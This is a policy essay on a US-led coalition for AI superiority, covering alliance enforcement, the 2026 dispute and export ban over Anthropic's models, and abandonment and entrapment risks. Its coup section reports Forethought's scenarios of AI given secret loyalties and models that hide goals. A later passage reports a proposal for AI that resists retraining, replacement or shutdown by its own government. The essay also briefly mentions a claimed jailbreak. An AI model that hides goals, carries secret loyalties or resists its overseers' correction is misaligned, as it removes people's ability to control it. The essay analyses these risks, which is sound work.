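Coalition members would also promise to reject AI-powered repression at home. Under the safeguards Amodei proposes, a court might control an off switch for autonomous weapons, which might also be trained to obey legitimate oversight. Governments could no longer bypass privacy law by buying personal data in bulk from companies. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

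Other members could easily check whether a country had passed a law against buying bulk data, but would find it much harder to check what its intelligence service did with a classified model. Amodei doesn't say who would judge violations. If each state's authority over its own affairs lets it judge its own violations, the rule has little force.

The Council of Europe and NATO responded differently after army officers seized power in Greece in 1967. Norway, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands took Greece to the Council's human rights commission, which found that the regime practised torture. Greece left the Council in 1969 to avoid expulsion. It remained in NATO, which valued its bases and has no procedure for expelling members. A coalition that seeks military superiority would also be tempted to keep a militarily useful member that had become a dictatorship.

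The European Union has a procedure for suspending a member's vote, but all the other governments must first agree that a serious breach exists. The European Parliament started the process against Hungary in 2018, and for years Poland's government promised to block it. In 2022 the EU began withholding billions of euros from Hungary instead, and the next year Hungary passed judicial reforms to recover some of the money. A coalition could likewise withhold surveillance software or new chips from an offender without expelling it.

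The threat of expulsion is credible only if the other members would rather lose what a member supplies than tolerate its conduct. They could probably replace Kazakhstan's minerals, but replacing South Korea's memory chips would take years. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours. If Yoon had prevailed, an AI coalition that included South Korea would have had to choose between its democratic standards and much of its memory supply.

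The United States would be harder still to punish, since the others would lose access to the best models and most of the compute. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The US government rejected the court's jurisdiction and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Allies that supply essential machines would have more leverage than Nicaragua had, but only if they acted together and accepted heavy losses.

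### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Americans themselves disagree about the limits the coalition would impose. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) follows the case in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

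The government has a serious argument, because voters elect presidents and legislators, not Anthropic, to decide how the armed forces fight. The appeals court's majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and a commander would not want a supplier to change a weapon's behaviour during a war. Anthropic's supporters can reply that Congress has not yet written rules for these uses, so a contract may be the only protection available. Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, and he also writes that companies cannot safely have full control of powerful AI, so the dispute is mostly about who sets the limits.

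An ally trying to find out whether the United States meets the coalition's standard would get one answer from the Pentagon, another from a leading AI company and conflicting rulings from the courts. Open politics is supposed to make democracies trustworthy, and here it lets the ally see the disagreement, but the ally still can't know which side will win.

Even if Anthropic won, its condition on surveillance would protect only Americans. Coalition members would share intelligence, so each could watch another member's citizens and pass the results to that member's government. A rule against AI-powered repression would have to cover people in every member state.

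### A seizure of power inside a democracy

A coalition of democracies could also break its promises if its leading country stopped being a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over an established democracy. The AI it describes would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

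Today anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. South Korea's constitutional court found that parliament had time to vote to lift martial law in 2024 because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that replaced those soldiers might carry out such orders without hesitation. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys such robots in a hurry because tension with a rival is rising. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, and the robots follow some illegal orders.

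The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order the company's AI systems to build it into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until some of them ran military equipment. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals until a chosen moment. A third danger is that a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover.

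All of this requires more capable AI than existed when Forethought wrote, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to give it important work. But the coalition's strategy would encourage both. A race with China gives armies a reason to deploy AI quickly, and secrecy lets fewer people see what is happening. The larger the American lead, the more a would-be autocrat in Washington could gain by capturing it. Forethought warns that a successful coup in the leading country might eventually give its organisers control over the rest of the world.

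Its proposed remedies include buying military AI from several companies, preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and sharing advanced systems with several independent parties. Those parties could include allies. If laboratories or governments in other member states had the same models, they could check them for hidden loyalties and would not be helpless against whoever controlled the American ones. Sharing the models would make a coup harder, but it would also give spies more places to steal them from.

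Forethought also recommends contract terms that forbid governments from using AI for a coup, with technical controls that no single leader can remove. The appeals court treated a supplier's power over its own models as a danger to national security, whereas Forethought would use that kind of power to restrain a president. A coalition could try to address both concerns by giving the controls to a court or a legislative committee instead of the company. Without controls of some kind, allies would have little protection if the American government fell to a coup. The Netherlands could stop servicing ASML's machines and South Korea could stop shipping memory, but the data centres they had already helped equip would keep running.

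## Abandonment: whether the leader will share its most capable systems

Allies could lose access to American models even without a coup, because an elected government in Washington might decide that sharing its best AI is too dangerous or that Americans should have it first. Abandonment means an ally's failure to give the support or access that a member counted on. The extreme case is a refusal to fight, but a late delivery, a weaker version of a model or a sudden loss of access can also leave a member worse off than it expected when it joined. America's allies had such a sudden loss in June 2026, when they lost access to two of the world's most capable models overnight.

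### Two fears that pull against each other

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984) that members of an alliance fear both abandonment and entrapment, which means being drawn by an ally into a conflict over interests they do not share. Whatever reduces one fear tends to increase the other. A state that worries about being abandoned can prove its loyalty by promising more and backing its ally in disputes, but the ally then has less reason to be careful, and the state is more likely to end up in its ally's war. If the state keeps its distance instead, the ally may decide that it is not worth defending.

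NATO's European members experienced both fears within a few years. In the late 1970s they doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs, and in 1979 the alliance agreed to station new American missiles in Europe, partly to tie American security to Europe's. By the time the missiles arrived in 1983, hundreds of thousands of Europeans were marching against them, afraid that the superpowers would fight a nuclear war on European soil.

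In Snyder's account, the strength of each fear depends largely on who needs whom more and how explicit the promise is. A smaller member of an AI coalition would be weak on both counts. It would rely on the United States for models, and neither Pax Silica nor Amodei's outline specifies which models it would get. It could make itself more valuable by cutting off sales to China or hosting data centres, but both would expose it to Chinese retaliation. Building its own model or keeping ties with Beijing would make it less dependent but also give Washington a reason to trust it less.

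### How Britain lost American help with the bomb and won it back

The closest precedent for sharing a decisive technology is the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in the theory, and their report that a uranium bomb was feasible helped persuade the United States to take the idea seriously. The Americans suggested a joint effort that autumn, but the British, sure of their lead, responded coolly. By the summer of 1942 the American project was pulling ahead, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British work, warned Winston Churchill that this work was "a dwindling asset". When Britain then asked for a partnership, American administrators saw little to gain, and in January 1943 they cut back the information they shared.

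Churchill regained much of Britain's access by appealing directly to Franklin Roosevelt. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on its secrets without each other's consent. A joint committee in Washington would oversee the collaboration. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. British scientists moved to American laboratories, including Los Alamos, where the first bombs were built. In September 1944 the two men agreed in a private memorandum that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat.

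Roosevelt died seven months later. American officials could not find their copy of the memorandum, which someone had filed among naval papers. Harry Truman signed a statement supporting full cooperation in November 1945, but in April 1946 he refused to help Britain build an atomic plant. That August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred Americans from passing atomic secrets to any foreign country, with no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed, and McMahon later told Churchill that he would not have pushed the act through if he had seen the agreement.

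Churchill and Roosevelt had made their agreement in secret, so it had no defenders in Congress. Legislators were also seriously worried about security after British police arrested Alan Nunn May in March 1946. Nunn May, a British physicist from the wartime project, had given information and uranium samples to the Soviet Union.

Britain still had a veto over the use of the bomb and a claim to half the uranium from the Belgian Congo, and the Americans wanted it to give up both. In January 1948 it gave up the veto and let the United States take all the Congo's output for two years. In return it got a limited exchange of information that did not cover weapons.

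In January 1947, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five of his ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. NATO did not yet exist, and they could not be sure that the United States would defend Britain. They also expected Washington to listen more carefully to a country that had the bomb. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

Several things then restored American help. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Americans began to fear that they were falling behind. Three weeks later Dwight Eisenhower, who thought the McMahon Act had treated Britain badly, promised Harold Macmillan he would ask Congress to change it. Britain was also hosting American bombers and had agreed to take American missiles. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial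 progress" on their own, and only Britain qualified. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it is still in force.

Britain therefore had to spend more than a decade duplicating American work to show that it was worth helping, and it regained access when it needed it least. An ally that wanted to repeat this with AI would need its own frontier model, which would take far more compute than any ally has. It would also need the leader's advantage to shrink, as America's did after Sputnik. If the coalition won a decisive strategic advantage, its smaller members would not get this second chance to regain access.

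### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. In April 2026 the company released the first one only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June it had extended the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Canada had just gained access (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*), and Anthropic had offered it to the EU after weeks of negotiation.

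On 2 June Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the US government examine their most capable models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the government would see these models before any "trusted partner" did, and that the threshold for including a model is classified.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest model, Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to make it safe for the public. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main demand, quoted by Bloomberg (2026), was that Anthropic obtain an individual licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The order covered both a British hospital and a British engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by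 nationality, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend asking for an exemption from the ban. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to Trump had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had suggested they would sooner lift the restrictions for the whole world than for one ally. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the US government to drop the ban. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington.

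The same day, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began a three-day meeting in Évian, France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks on 16 June about exempting a limited number of countries from the ban. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing was in everyone's interest because the allies' financial systems are connected. On 17 June Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks. The next day the office of Representative Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick to question any use of export law against a model.

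Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all of them American. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) put their number at more than 100. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for releasing future models. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait while Anthropic and the government decided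 which of them to admit.

### Why Washington did it, and how allies took it

Officials gave several reasons. One told Axios that another company, which later reports named as Amazon, claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, warning that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

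The danger was real, since Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) plays down the jailbreak. The company says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it found only minor ones and other public models could do the same. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's version.

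Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, records two other explanations in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people blamed Anthropic's running dispute with the Pentagon, while others thought the company had angered the White House by giving a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without permission. If the second explanation is right, sharing with an ally helped cause the ban.

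The order's legal basis was also weak. Export lawyers told Reuters that customers use models remotely, and that export rules do not cover remote access. Chinese companies were using the same gap to rent American chips abroad. The Commerce Department relied on a power over emerging technologies that it had never used. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to. As in 1946, people responsible for guarding secrets could overrule a policy towards allies without consulting the people running it.

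The June 2026 ban was a milder case than 1946. The United States had never promised anyone access to these models, the ban also applied to Americans, and it lasted 18 days. Britain was treated the same as Germany or Brazil, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. When the US government began to relax the ban, it started with American organisations, which fits the official's argument that America had to protect itself first. That argument gets stronger as models get more dangerous, so allies can be least sure of receiving the systems that would matter most for military superiority.

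Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". Mark Carney compared the episode with the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single provider. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, pointed out that drones and counter-drone systems now use the most capable models. Some European legislators said that Washington had a "kill switch". Froman argued that the United States had shown that it controls a chokepoint, as China does with magnets. Other countries, in his view, now had to choose between models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese.

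NATO's leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says the closing statement was expected to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree, and predicted talks on the margins instead. The State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, planned to go partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. As a senator, she could perhaps introduce a bill, but the Commerce Department had made the decision.

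In the months that followed, allies got more access but no more control over it. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partners who receive their best cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. In November, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO's central institutions were using its cyber models to process up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. Agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

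OpenAI's programme is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the leader. Attackers who break into a NATO network can reach American secrets, so the United States has its own reasons to help allies defend their networks, but it has less reason to share a system for designing weapons.

A company can withhold access too. In September, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A week after OpenAI's announcement, the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) concluded that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States.

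### Needing allies less after winning

A commitment problem arises when nobody believes a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. The leader of an AI coalition has this problem with its allies. While it is building its lead, it needs their chipmaking machines, memory, electricity and restraint towards China. In return, it offers them, among other things, later access to its most capable systems, at a time when its AI may be able to design the machines and run the factories itself. Even if the leader is sincere when it makes this promise, its interests will have changed by the time it must deliver.

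The table puts numbers on this for one ally that makes essential equipment. Without a deal, both sides get 0.

| | While the leader builds its lead | Once it has the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ally's help to the leader | 50 | 4 |
| Cost to the leader of sharing its AI | 5 | 15 |
| Value of access to the ally | 10 | 30 |
| Cost to the ally of helping | 20 | 0 |

At first, the ally can threaten to withhold something worth 50 to the leader, and the leader loses only 5 by sharing. Later, what the ally can withhold is worth 4, and the leader loses 15 by sharing, because a leak would do more harm and exclusive use brings more power. The leader then gains 11 by ending the arrangement.

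If the leader kept its word, it would gain 34 over the two periods and the ally would gain 20. But an ally that expects the leader to stop sharing expects to lose 10, since it would give up 20 to help and get back only the early access. It refuses, and neither side gains anything. The ally would take the deal if it thought the leader had at least a one-in-three chance of keeping its promise. Allies in past wars kept their promises more often than that, about two-thirds of the time by one count, but few of them were about to stop needing one another.

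The leader could solve part of this by paying early. If it gave the ally another 10 at the start, the ally would break even without having to trust anyone, and the leader would still gain 35. Early payment compensates for lost exports, but it does little for an ally whose main worry is being defenceless later, because the money would not buy a model that the leader refuses to sell.

The numbers also depend on the winner having little use for allies. After 1945 the United States made about half the world's manufactured goods, yet it paid to rebuild Western Europe and promised to defend it. But it withheld the bomb, and its rivalry with the Soviet Union made allies valuable. Forethought, in an essay on how middle powers could avoid being left behind, gives an economic reason for optimism. AI has to work with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United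 States, and competing AI companies would want to sell to the businesses that have them. This could keep the ally's help worth more than 4 for a long time. But in June 2026 Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers, and it still cut them off within hours because the law required it to.

### Ways to bind the leader

In the example, any arrangement that imposed a penalty of more than 11 on the leader for breaking the promise would solve the problem. Someone must still be able to impose that penalty after the leader has pulled ahead.

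In a chips-for-access bargain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep supplying the United States with chipmaking machines and chips as long as it kept sharing its models. The suppliers could enforce the bargain themselves by stopping deliveries. An embargo would work slowly, though, whereas Washington ended foreign access to Fable 5 in an evening. If a leader replaces a fifth of its chips each year, a one-year embargo would leave it with 80 percent of its compute. Even so, a leader in a close race with China could not risk going a year without adding compute. The bargain would fail once the leader could make its own chips or already had enough of them to achieve military superiority.

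Forethought argues that the threat needs an alternative buyer and that China is the only serious one, so middle powers should be willing to sell it their chips and chipmaking machines if the United States denies them the AI they need for their security. The essay concedes that this is far from anything governments now consider. The threat would be hard to believe from Taiwan or Japan, because they would be arming the country they fear most. It would be more plausible from the Dutch, who are farther away, but any ally that made it would confirm the suspicion that giving it access is a security risk. Refusing to sell to either side would be easier to believe and would damage the coalition less.

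Forethought also suggests that allies host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access. Hosting would give a company some independence from its own government. But hosting would not have helped in June, because Lutnick's order applied worldwide. A host government could seize the building and its chips, but a company that expected this could delete the model first.

**Shared custody of models.** An ally that held its own copy of the leader's model weights and had enough compute to run the model could keep using it whatever Washington ordered, without relying on a court or a partner. But the copy would soon be out of date if the leader stopped sending new versions. An older model might still protect the ally's networks, but it would lose to a newer one in a war.

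The leader could reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the copies and dividing the key, so that nobody could open them alone. NATO has long used similar arrangements for nuclear weapons. The American Thor missiles that Britain accepted in 1958 needed a British officer to start the launch and an American officer to arm the warhead, so Britain could stop the missiles but could not fire them without American consent. But an ally that fears abandonment needs a copy it can open without the leader's consent. An agreement might allow this in defined circumstances, for example if any two of three allied governments declared that the leader had cut off access. The United States would then be trusting those governments with its most dangerous technology when relations had broken down.

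**Voting shares.** Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite telephone system, gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The American company Comsat started with 61 percent. Major decisions needed the support of members holding at least 12.5 percentage points beyond Comsat's share, so the United States could block any decision but could not make major ones alone. Agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share of the votes at 40 percent. An AI project structured like this could let allies buy votes on who gets access and when.

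The other members had little control over what the United States did outside the organisation. When France and West Germany built the Symphonie communications satellites, the United States would launch them only if the owners did not use them commercially. Europeans responded by developing the Ariane rocket. Similarly, if an AI project's board voted to share a model, an American export order could stop its staff from sharing it. Votes would bind the leader only if the weights and much of the compute were in places its government could not reach, or if Congress had ratified a treaty that overrode the export rules. The votes would stop mattering once the leader could build something better outside the project.

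In **an allied public-private partnership**, governments could provide sites, electricity and money, while companies provided engineers and models. The contract could guarantee each country's access. A court could make a company pay damages for breaking the contract, but the company would probably have a defence if its government had ordered it to stop. If one of the partners were an American company, Lutnick's successor as US commerce secretary could send another letter ending the partnership's best service.

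A partnership without American companies would be safer from such a letter. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, when the United States supplied nearly all the enriched fuel for Western reactors. Urenco, the company they formed, now belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, and has plants in all three countries. In AI, the German defence company Helsing has an alliance with the French model developer Mistral, and Britain has a £500 million fund for its own AI companies. Urenco succeeded because a reactor runs just as well on European fuel. A second-best AI model may be good enough for a hospital, but it is much less adequate for an army whose enemy has the best one. The partnership would protect its members only while its models stayed close to the best, and they would have to keep paying for it even in years when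 their access to American models seemed secure.

**Power to disable data centres.** The most drastic proposal would let the allies destroy or shut down US data centres if the United States withdrew access. This would give the allies a kill switch, reversing the situation Europeans complain about. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and expects it to become realistic only after governments understand how much is at stake. A related suggestion is to put data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space. A less drastic version would use chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their permission.

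The allies would enforce the bargain themselves by threatening a shutdown they could carry out in minutes, but a shutdown would also wreck the coalition's defences. If the leader in the example would lose 60 from a shutdown, the threat deters it only when it sees more than about an 18 percent chance (11/60) that the allies would go through with it. A threat from an ally that was angry about losing a model but still relied on American troops might not be very believable. China would have a strong motive to hack the switch, or to frighten one of its holders into using it. The leader would have to accept the switch while it still needed allies and leave it in place after it no longer did. An AI capable of giving the leader a decisive advantage might also be able to get around the locks.

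**AI that refuses to be used against allies.** Forethought's fallback is for the United States to design its most powerful AI systems so that they would never help it to attack allied countries or override their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, giving up only an option it presumably does not want. The systems would have to enforce the promise even against an American government that tried to retrain them, replace them or bomb their data centres. Forethought admits that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane, and that allies could hardly verify the promise. Besides inspecting how developers trained a model, allies would need to know whether people and other AI systems together could ever defeat it.

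Since the allies' leverage shrinks as the American lead grows, Forethought wants them to start now with smaller demands. They could ask to see the rules that govern AI systems inside the American government, and press for military AI that obeys international law.

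## Entrapment: being drawn into a conflict by an ally

An ally with guaranteed access to American AI would have less reason to fear abandonment, but it would share more of the danger from that AI. China might retaliate against an ally for something the United States alone had decided to do.

In "Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States" (2011), the political scientist Tongfi Kim distinguishes two ways an alliance can draw a state into a war it would otherwise have avoided. A state is entangled if it fights to honour an alliance commitment, whoever caused the war. Entrapment is a type of entanglement in which the ally brought on the conflict through risky or aggressive conduct that the agreement did not call for. If Russia invaded Estonia without provocation and Portugal sent troops to honour its NATO commitment, Portugal would be entangled but not entrapped. It would be entrapped if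 Estonia had provoked the invasion by seizing a Russian border town, counting on NATO's protection.

By this definition, whether a member has been entrapped depends partly on what it signed. A government that joined a coalition openly formed to gain military superiority accepted some risk of provoking China. Pax Silica's signatories agreed only to cooperate on supply chains and investment, so if American military AI provoked an attack on a signatory's data centre, that signatory could more fairly call it entrapment.

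### Whether protection makes allies bolder

A promise of defence can make an ally less careful because it expects to be rescued, just as an insured driver may take less care because the insurer pays for part of any accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Some old treaties resembled insurance policies in specifying how much help each side would receive. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* describes one from 1656, in which Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses in case of attack, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return.

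Benson and colleagues argue that emboldening a protected state can make war less likely. Suppose a rival gains 10 if its target gives in to a threat and loses 20 if the target fights. The rival gains on average from threatening only if the chance of a fight is below one-third, so it threatens a target that would fight 20 percent of the time on its own. If an ally's support raises that to 50 percent, the rival makes no threat and the ally never has to send troops. This works only when the rival starts the crises, because emboldening a protected state that starts them itself adds to the danger of war.

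The evidence that protected states start more trouble is weak. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, examined 792 cases of states facing a crisis between 1918 and 2016. Weaker states that had a defence pact with a major power were less likely to respond with force, probably because the major power could threaten to withdraw its help. The effect was clearest during the Cold War. Banka (2025), in *Dangerous allies?*, found that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had avoided escalation in tense moments, although critics often accuse them of dragging the United States towards war with Russia. They are so much weaker than Russia that they would suffer first in a war.

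Treaties can also limit moral hazard by setting conditions. When the United States promised to defend Taiwan in 1954, the two governments exchanged letters requiring them to agree before Taiwan used force, except in an emergency requiring self-defence. Chiang Kai-shek therefore could not attack the mainland and then demand American help. States in alliances with such conditions have generally been less likely to start conflicts, according to a RAND review of the research, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021).

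*The Dilemma of Bilateral Asymmetric Alliances* (Ma, 2023) summarises Kim's argument that a state that fears entrapment will want an escape clause, but needs bargaining power to get one. Weaker states therefore have to accept the risk more often. In an AI coalition, the United States could write exceptions for itself, while most members would have to accept the terms on offer.

Two papers disagree about whether a looser arrangement, in which nobody has promised to fight, is safer. *Entente versus Alliance* uses a formal model to argue that such ambiguity can deter an enemy while leaving each partner some freedom to stay out. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, thinks informal ties are more dangerous because they set no clear limit on the protector's commitment. Onea's example is the Crimean War, which followed Russia's demand in 1853 for what amounted to a protectorate over the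 Ottoman Empire. No treaty obliged Britain to defend the Ottomans, so they deliberately put themselves in danger of defeat, knowing that abandoning them would hurt British leaders politically at home. Britain joined the war, in which about 750,000 people died.

Pax Silica, which includes no defence commitment, resembles the Ottoman case more than the Taiwanese one. Defense Priorities' *Who is an ally and why does it matter* (2024) warns that states without a treaty may wrongly believe they have American protection, and then neglect their defences or provoke an enemy. Sharing military AI could worsen this problem. Banka quotes the political scientist Michael Beckley's view that the riskiest allies are strong enough to start a war but too weak to finish it alone. A few thousand capable autonomous drones might put a small state in that category.

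### Beckley's count of American disputes

*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) argues that allies rarely drag the United States into conflicts. Beckley examined all 188 militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states, in which the United States took part from 1948 to 2010. In 18 of them, he found evidence that an alliance had led American leaders to depart from their country's own interests. These 18 disputes belonged to five conflicts, namely the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, he found other important motives or signs that allies had held the Americans back. He also counted four cases in which alliances prevented the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or went back on a commitment.

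Eighteen of 188 disputes is just under 10 percent, but the count gives a brief show of force the same weight as the Vietnam War, in which about 58,000 Americans died. Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, also thinks Beckley's definition of entrapment leaves out much of what critics of alliances fear. American officials said they had to fight in Vietnam to keep the trust of Japan and NATO. Beckley calls this "self-entrapment" because NATO allies had not wanted the United States to intervene. Lind replies that without the alliances, the United States would have had no such reputation to protect. Beckley did not examine the other 170 disputes as closely, and Lind finds the same worry about credibility in the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis.

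Priebe and colleagues list a different set of five conflicts in which entanglement played some part: Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two confrontations in the Taiwan Strait. But they know of no war in which the United States fought for an ally that had become reckless because of the American promise to defend it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about entanglement, and the United States has almost never been entrapped in Kim's narrower sense.

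That record omits the conflicts the United States stayed out of, and counting them might strengthen Beckley's case. It also covers only the most powerful ally, which can refuse a weaker partner more safely than the partner can refuse it. South Korea sent more than 300,000 soldiers to Vietnam over eight years, partly because it feared that Washington would otherwise move American troops there from Korea. About 5,000 of the South Korean soldiers died. Onea uses the term "reverse entrapment" for cases where a protector draws the state it protects into a conflict.

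### A risk the members don't vote on

Reverse entrapment, in which the leader draws its allies into a conflict, is the greater danger for most members of an AI coalition. The leader could do this without asking them for troops, simply by training a more capable system. American companies decide when to do that. Pax Silica gives the other members no say, and Amodei's plan would coordinate safety rules but not give them a vote on whether a training run goes ahead.

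Suppose a training run is worth 5 to the leader and 1 to the other members together, and raises the chance of a Chinese attack by two percentage points. In an attack, the leader would lose 100 and the others 300, because more of the likely targets are on their territory. The leader expects to gain 5 and lose 2 from the added risk, so it goes ahead. The others expect to gain 1 and lose 6. The coalition as a whole is worse off by 2.

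If the run raised the chance of attack by only one percentage point, the coalition would gain 2 overall, but the other members would still lose 2. The leader would gain 4, so it could compensate them and keep the rest. With a vote, the other members would stop the first run and could demand payment for the second. But the leader knows far more than they do about what a new model can do, and nobody can measure the added risk to within a percentage point. A member might also exaggerate its fears to get a larger payment.

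Weaker allies have sometimes managed to restrain a stronger one. During the Taiwan crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand urged the United States to make Chiang's forces leave the disputed islands. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) describes how South Korea tried to calm three crises between the United States and North Korea. It consulted Washington while affirming its loyalty, sought support from other governments and offered the North inducements to negotiate. All three methods require the ally to know that a crisis has begun. A training run inside a company's data centre gives allies no comparable warning, so they may learn of a dangerous capability at about the same time as China does.

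### Host states as targets

Japan worried in the late 1950s that American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China, while its security treaty gave it no way to influence American decisions. The 1960 revision partly addressed this by committing Washington to consult Tokyo before using the bases for combat operations that were not in defence of Japan. Japan's fear of entrapment has since weakened. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, found little concern about it in Japan, but suggested that American attention to Taiwan might be increasing such concern in South Korea, which hosts about 28,500 American troops.

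For an AI coalition, the equivalent of the bases would be chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea, ASML's factories in the Netherlands, and data centres in places such as the Gulf. A rival that wanted to slow American AI could attack these without striking the territory of the United States, which has nuclear weapons. Most are civilian buildings that depend on exposed power lines and cooling equipment, and some have few substitutes.

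China has had a reason to spare many of these sites because it buys from them, but technology denial weakens that reason. Once a Taiwanese factory supplies only the coalition, Beijing sees it as part of an enemy's war industry rather than a shared asset. Besides losing sales, a host that cuts off China may therefore need air defences, guards and spare transformers, and it has a fair claim that the other members should help pay for them.

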